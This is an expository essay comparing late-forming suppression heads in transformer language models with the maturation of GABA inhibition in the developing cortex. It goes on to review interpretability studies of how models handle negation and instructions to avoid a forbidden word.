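Copying may form before suppression because it is right more often. Dahiya and Blondin tested this in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of three symbols. When all three symbols differed, the right answer was the last one. When the third repeated the first, as in A, B, A, the right answer was B. Between 90% and 98% of the sequences followed the copying rule. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below the chance level of 1% or 2% during training.

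A common rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to make accuracy fall temporarily. The experiment doesn't show that these small networks contain copying and suppressing heads like those in Pythia.

The frequency of the exception also matters in language models. The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on ordinary text and replaced some passages with sentences like those in the name task. When they replaced 5% or 15% of the passages, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered to about 90%. When they replaced 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first check after training began and ended at 76%. Two other models, trained only on web text, preferred the repeated name for long periods and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

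The pattern appears in some tasks but not all. In a test of factual recall with a competing fact, accuracy fell from 57% to 8% before rising to 92%, and a suppressing head again became important only late in training. Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them. Replacing the residual stream at that noun had a small positive effect throughout training, with no reversal.

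### GABA before it inhibits

Inhibition in the cortex also becomes stronger during development, and GABA may not inhibit every young cell. When GABA opens a cell's chloride channels, the cell's voltage moves towards a level that depends on how much chloride is inside. At body temperature, this level is roughly

$$E_{Cl} = -61.5\,\log_{10}\frac{[Cl^-]_{out}}{[Cl^-]_{in}} \text{ millivolts}$$

where the brackets are concentrations. Suppose a cell rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −45, and the chloride concentration outside is 130 units. With 7 units inside, $E_{Cl}$ is −78, so GABA moves the cell away from firing. With 30 units inside, it is −39, so GABA can make the cell fire.

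Young neurons contain more chloride because NKCC1, a protein that brings chloride in, initially outweighs KCC2, which removes it, according to *Gabaergic Interneurons in Early Brain Development*. In the rodent cortex, this balance shifts during the first week after birth. The review *Regulated degradation of KCC2, a potassium-chloride co-transporter* reports that adding KCC2 to immature neurons is enough to make GABA inhibitory.

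However, depolarization, a change in voltage towards the firing threshold, doesn't always excite a cell. With 20 units of chloride inside, the example cell moves from −70 to −50 millivolts, short of its threshold of −45. The open channels also let other currents leak away, an effect called shunting. In 2015, Kirmse and colleagues reported that GABA depolarizes cortical neurons in newborn mice but inhibits network activity. In a commentary on that study, *GABA Depolarizes Immature Neurons and Inhibits Network Activity*, Zilberter (2015) highlights a 16-fold drop in the cells' electrical resistance. After such a drop, a steady current that would have changed a cell's voltage by 16 millivolts would change it by only 1.

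Zilberter took the study as evidence that GABA is inhibitory even in the newborn brain. Ben-Ari (2015) objected in another commentary, *GABA depolarizes immature neurons and inhibits network activity*, that anaesthesia can alter GABA signals and that applying GABA to the surface of the cortex doesn't reproduce its release at synapses.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different parts of the brain. In *Excitatory actions of GABA in the intact neonatal rodent hippocampus in vitro*, Valeeva, Valiullina and Khazipov (2013) found that GABA increased activity in the hippocampus of newborn rodents. They used intact tissue because slicing can injure cells and might itself make GABA excitatory. *When Are Depolarizing GABAergic Responses Excitatory?* describes a later experiment in which Murata and Colonnese controlled interneurons in living mice. On the third day after birth, activating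 interneurons increased activity in the hippocampus but reduced it in the visual cortex. By the seventh day, interneurons inhibited activity in the hippocampus too. The evidence for early excitation is therefore stronger in the hippocampus than in the cortex.

### Inhibition that opens a window for learning

Even where interneurons inhibit from an early age, they do so weakly at first. *An increase of inhibition drives the developmental decorrelation of neural activity* reports that interneurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex already inhibit other cells in the first week after birth, and that inhibition then strengthens relative to excitation. As this happens, cells stop firing in large synchronized bursts and fire more independently. Electrical recordings suggest a similar change in newborn babies.

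PV cells mature especially late. According to *The Role of Inhibitory Interneurons in Circuit Assembly and Refinement*, PV cells in the mouse visual cortex begin to make parvalbumin only in the second week after birth, and their electrical properties and synapses develop extensively during the second and third weeks. Their inhibition of pyramidal cells strengthens when the eyes open.

This growth affects when the visual cortex can learn from certain kinds of experience. During a critical period early in life, covering one eye makes many cortical cells respond more to the other. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying Activity-Dependent GABAergic Synapse Development and Plasticity* describes two experiments that link this period to inhibition. Hensch and colleagues found that covering an eye didn't cause the usual shift in mice without an enzyme that makes GABA at synapses. Diazepam, which strengthens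 the effect of GABA, restored the shift. Fagiolini and Hensch brought the critical period forward by giving diazepam to young mice.

Experience also affects how inhibition grows. In the visual cortex, inhibition triples in strength before and during the critical period, but raising animals in the dark prevents this increase and delays the period, according to *GABA through the Ages*. Inhibition may later help end the period as well. *Stability in the Face of Change* cites experiments in which suppressing inhibitory PV cells before the end of the critical period extended critical-period learning into adulthood.

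### A shared principle or a coincidence of order

Suppression might come late in both systems because lowering a signal is of little use until something produces it. Heads that suppress copied words can reduce the loss only once other components copy those words. In the cortex, the activity of pyramidal cells helps determine which interneurons survive, so excitation also influences the development of inhibition. But the same reasoning applies to almost any system that corrects its own output, so we learn little from it about language models or the cortex in particular.

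The details of development differ considerably between L8H9 and cortical inhibition. L8H9 had almost no effect on the repeated name at first, whereas interneurons already inhibit cells in the very young cortex. Where GABA does excite cells early on, its effect later reverses sign, but L8H9's effect went from near zero to strongly negative. Adding KCC2 to a young neuron and copying trained weights into an early model both show that a later-developing part can change how a network behaves. However, KCC2 changes how the receiving cell responds to GABA, while the transplanted weights change what the suppressing head attends to and writes.

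The consequences for learning also differ. In the cortex, stronger inhibition helps to open and close a critical period. In Pythia, a training algorithm adjusts the weights at every step, and Dahiya and Blondin report no evidence that the suppressing head controls what other parts of the model can learn. On present evidence, the similarity between Pythia's order of copying first and suppression later and the order of cortical development is therefore mostly a coincidence.

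Two experiments on language models could change this judgement. Researchers could delay copying by changing the training text and check whether suppression also appears later, as expected if copying makes suppression useful. They could also prevent suppressing heads from forming during training, much as Hensch and colleagues reduced GABA in mice. If the model then failed to learn tasks that don't require suppression, the comparison with critical periods would be much stronger.

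## Avoiding a word on instruction: negation and forbidden words

A language model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should avoid answering "Madrid". Avoiding the word looks like inhibition, but doesn't mean a suppressing head or neuron was responsible.

Suppose that for the question without "not", the model gives "Madrid" a logit of 6 and "Paris" a logit of 3. If we ignore all other words, "Madrid" has a probability of 95%. Adding "not" could activate a head that subtracts 4 from "Madrid". It could instead make a head that adds 5 to "Madrid" add only 1, or make some component add 4 to "Paris". In all three cases, the probability of "Paris" rises to 73%.

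The logits of other cities can reveal the third case, because "Paris" then also pulls ahead of "Lisbon". The first two cases leave the same logits, so researchers have to compare what the components write with and without "not" to tell subtraction from lost support.

### Building the alternative

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how a model completes sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the suppression account, the model makes animal words in general more likely, then makes amphibian words less likely. In the construction account, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" and uses this to promote words such as "dog".

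Researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, with and without a negation, and tested six base models with around 7 billion parameters each. A model was correct if it gave the right answer a higher logit than one wrong alternative. Accuracy was between 91.8% and 96.5% without the negation but only 45.2% to 57.6% with it. Adding the negation shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but often by too little to change which answer had the higher logit.

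To find the attention layers involved, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and the first token, which stops heads from bringing in anything from the rest of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14 but improved when they did it around layer 17. Blocking every attention layer from a well-chosen point onwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. They conclude that some later heads promote words associated with the prompt, such as "frog", whether or not it contains "not". Many of the failures therefore come from excitation in later layers, and the model can fail to avoid a word even when its negation mechanism works.

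Zhou and colleagues next applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model label the highest- and lowest-ranked words. For more than 80% of the prompts, at least one layer promoted a word that fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, at least one layer suppressed a word related to the phrase itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

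The promoted words are good evidence that construction occurs, but the two percentages are a poor measure of its relative importance. They are shares of prompts and don't measure how far each logit moved. A prompt counted if even one fitting word was in the top ten at any of nine layers, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

If researchers apply the logit lens only to the negated prompt, it also misses heads that still raise a word's logit, but by less than in the positive sentence. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of "frog" in the positive sentence and 1 in the negated one. "Frog" wouldn't appear among the words the head lowers.

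### Restoring five heads

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the same heads with and without negation. They first tested eight models on question pairs from a test set of 52,743. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

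To study the mechanism, they used open models and only cases in which the model had given a suitable alternative. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, they selected five heads whose attention changed most under negation. They then ran the negated question again, but gave these heads the outputs they had produced for the original question. The share of the negation's effect that this undoes is

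$$\frac{g_{neg} - g_{int}}{g_{neg} - g_{orig}}$$

where $g$ is the logarithm of the alternative's probability minus the logarithm of the original answer's probability. The subscripts stand for the negated question, the negated question with the intervention, and the original question. If "Paris" trails "Madrid" by 7 in the original question and leads by 3 in the negated one, an intervention that cuts the lead to 0.86 has undone 21.4% of the change.

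This was the average for the five heads, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. The difference between selected and random heads was therefore similar in both models, at 19 and 17.5 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the selected heads help to change the answer, but the 21.4% figure doesn't measure suppression. The heads seem to do different things. L31H13's attention to words such as "Spain", which identify the original answer, falls from 36% to 9% when negation succeeds. The head seems to retrieve "Madrid" less, which reduces support for that answer rather than suppressing it. Restoring only what L31H13 takes from those words undid 0.8% of the negation's effect, so this head explains little by itself.

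L25H8 may be closer to a suppressing head, since removing its output from negated questions made the original answer about four times as probable. However, later components that respond to the head could have caused this increase, and Yoon and colleagues interpret L25H8 mainly as promoting the general category of answer, such as cities.

They also identified 256 neurons that they describe as promoting particular alternatives. Restoring the activations of these neurons undid 24.7% of the negation's effect, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. But when the researchers doubled the changes that negation causes in these neurons, the probability of the original answer fell sharply and the probability of the alternative fell too. The alternative became more likely relative to the original answer mainly because the original answer's probability fell more, so these neurons promote the alternative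 only in that relative sense.

A better sign of promotion is that the models have usual alternatives. A model that promoted "Paris" whenever a question about capitals contained "not" would more easily avoid "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", but would be more likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?" Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer 53% of the time when the original answer differed from its usual alternative, but only 34% of the time when the two were the same.

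The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models promote alternatives. Zhou and colleagues' method identifies the promoted words but can miss when a word loses support. Restoring heads captures any change in what they write but doesn't show whether they subtract from a word's score. The prompts also differ, since "amphibian" appears in the text but "Madrid" doesn't. Neither study shows that models process negation mainly through heads that subtract from a word's score, as L10H7 does.

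### Heads that affect a forbidden word

Because instructions such as "Do not mention sheep" name the word to avoid, they seem more likely to involve suppressing heads. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, in which people tried not to think of a white bear. Mann, Saxena and colleagues disabled each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured the effect on the forbidden word's score. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few lowered or raised it by up to 4 logits. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17.

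Mann and colleagues also classify 29.7% of the heads as suppressing and 26.7% as amplifying. That is more than half of all heads, so many of them must have had very small effects.

A head can lower the probability of a forbidden word without responding to the instruction. "Do not mention sheep" puts "sheep" into the text, so if the model then predicts "sheep", a copy-suppressing head could lower its probability just as it would after "Be sure to mention sheep". Mann and colleagues cite L10H7 as a head that lowers the probability of forbidden words, but McDougall and colleagues' evidence is about repeated words, not instructions. Disabling a head also affects later heads, so a head that appears to raise a word's probability might do so by turning off a later head that lowers it. These experiments measured the word's probability, not whether the model wrote it.

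### Attention to the forbidden word

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that forbid a concept with prompts that request it. In Llama-3.1-8B, overall attention to the words naming the concept was slightly lower when the prompt forbade it, but a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, attended to those words more. The largest increase was 0.068, in L14H4.

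Such an increase in one head would raise the average over more than 1,000 heads by less than 0.0001, so it is easy to miss in overall attention. But the increase doesn't show that L14H4 suppresses anything, because a head that copies a word has to attend to it too. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational.

They also found that avoiding a word doesn't remove the concept from the model. Simple classifiers could still detect a forbidden concept in the residual stream when the model avoided naming it. The signal was generally weaker than when the prompt requested the concept but much stronger than when the prompt didn't refer to it. This was true even when the instruction described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions".

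In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared successes with failures by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" and instructing it not to use the expected word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction would have been below 20%, and in 44% when it would have been at least 80%.

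The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't explain the failures. Rana averaged attention over all heads, so the model could still have a few specialized heads like those that Ramnauth and Scassellati found.

Rana also measured how the last layer directly changed the forbidden word's logit, using prompts for which the word would otherwise have had a probability of at least 80%:

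| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| The model uses the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

In successes, attention lowers the word's logit by 0.4 more than in failures, and the feed-forward neurons raise it by 2.7 less. In this layer, successful avoidance therefore has more to do with weaker support for the word than with stronger subtraction. The comparison is limited because the neurons may also raise the logits of other words, which these figures don't include. Rana also defines failure as the word appearing, so some difference between the groups is inevitable.

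Naming the forbidden word can also make it more likely to appear. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In most failures, though, the instruction lowered the probability too little or barely changed it.

### Holding back in people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether failing to do something requires an inhibitory process. In "In Opposition to Inhibition" (2003), MacLeod and colleagues argued that many findings that seem to show inhibition have other explanations. In one kind of memory experiment, people see a series of words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. They later recall fewer of the words they were told to forget, perhaps because they stopped rehearsing those words rather than because they inhibited the memories. Similarly, "Madrid" loses support when L31H13 attends less to "Spain".

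Aron's 2007 review, "The Neural Basis of Inhibition in Cognitive Control", defends the idea of an inhibitory process. His case is strongest for stopping a movement. In the stop-signal task, people press a button as soon as they see a cue, but on some trials a later signal means they should not press it. The response is already under way by then, so weak support for starting it can't easily explain how they stop. Damage to part of the right frontal cortex makes people slower to stop, which suggests that stopping depends on particular brain circuits.

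Cells that help to stop a movement can be excitatory. In one proposed route, cells in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, release glutamate and excite inhibitory cells elsewhere. Those inhibitory cells then reduce activity in the thalamus, which makes movement less likely. Conversely, activating VIP cells, a type of inhibitory cell in the cortex, made mice better at detecting changes in contrast.

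People can also hold back one response by preparing another. If the cells for saying "Madrid" and "Paris" inhibit each other through interneurons, exciting the "Paris" cells makes "Madrid" less likely. This involves neural inhibition but no separate process for stopping "Madrid". In a language model, the softmax creates the same competition without any inhibitory component.

### From behaviour to parts

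Neither success nor failure at avoiding a word shows whether a model has a part that suppresses it. In the failures that Yoon and colleagues reported, attention head L31H13's attention to the original answer's source still fell from 38% to 17%, but the model repeated the answer.

Gemma has difficulty when its most likely alternative is also wrong, which suggests that it promotes a competitor to the forbidden word. But behaviour alone can't show whether a word became less likely through subtraction or through lost support if both leave the same probabilities.

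To show that a head carries out an instruction to avoid a word, researchers would need to find that it writes against the word, that it does so more after "Do not mention sheep" than after "Mention sheep", and that removing this difference makes the model use the word more often. None of the three forbidden-word studies establishes all of this for any single head. Similarly, to show that particular interneurons hold back a response, researchers would need to find that the cells inhibit the activity that produces it, that they do so more when the person or animal has to withhold it, and that silencing them causes more mistaken responses.
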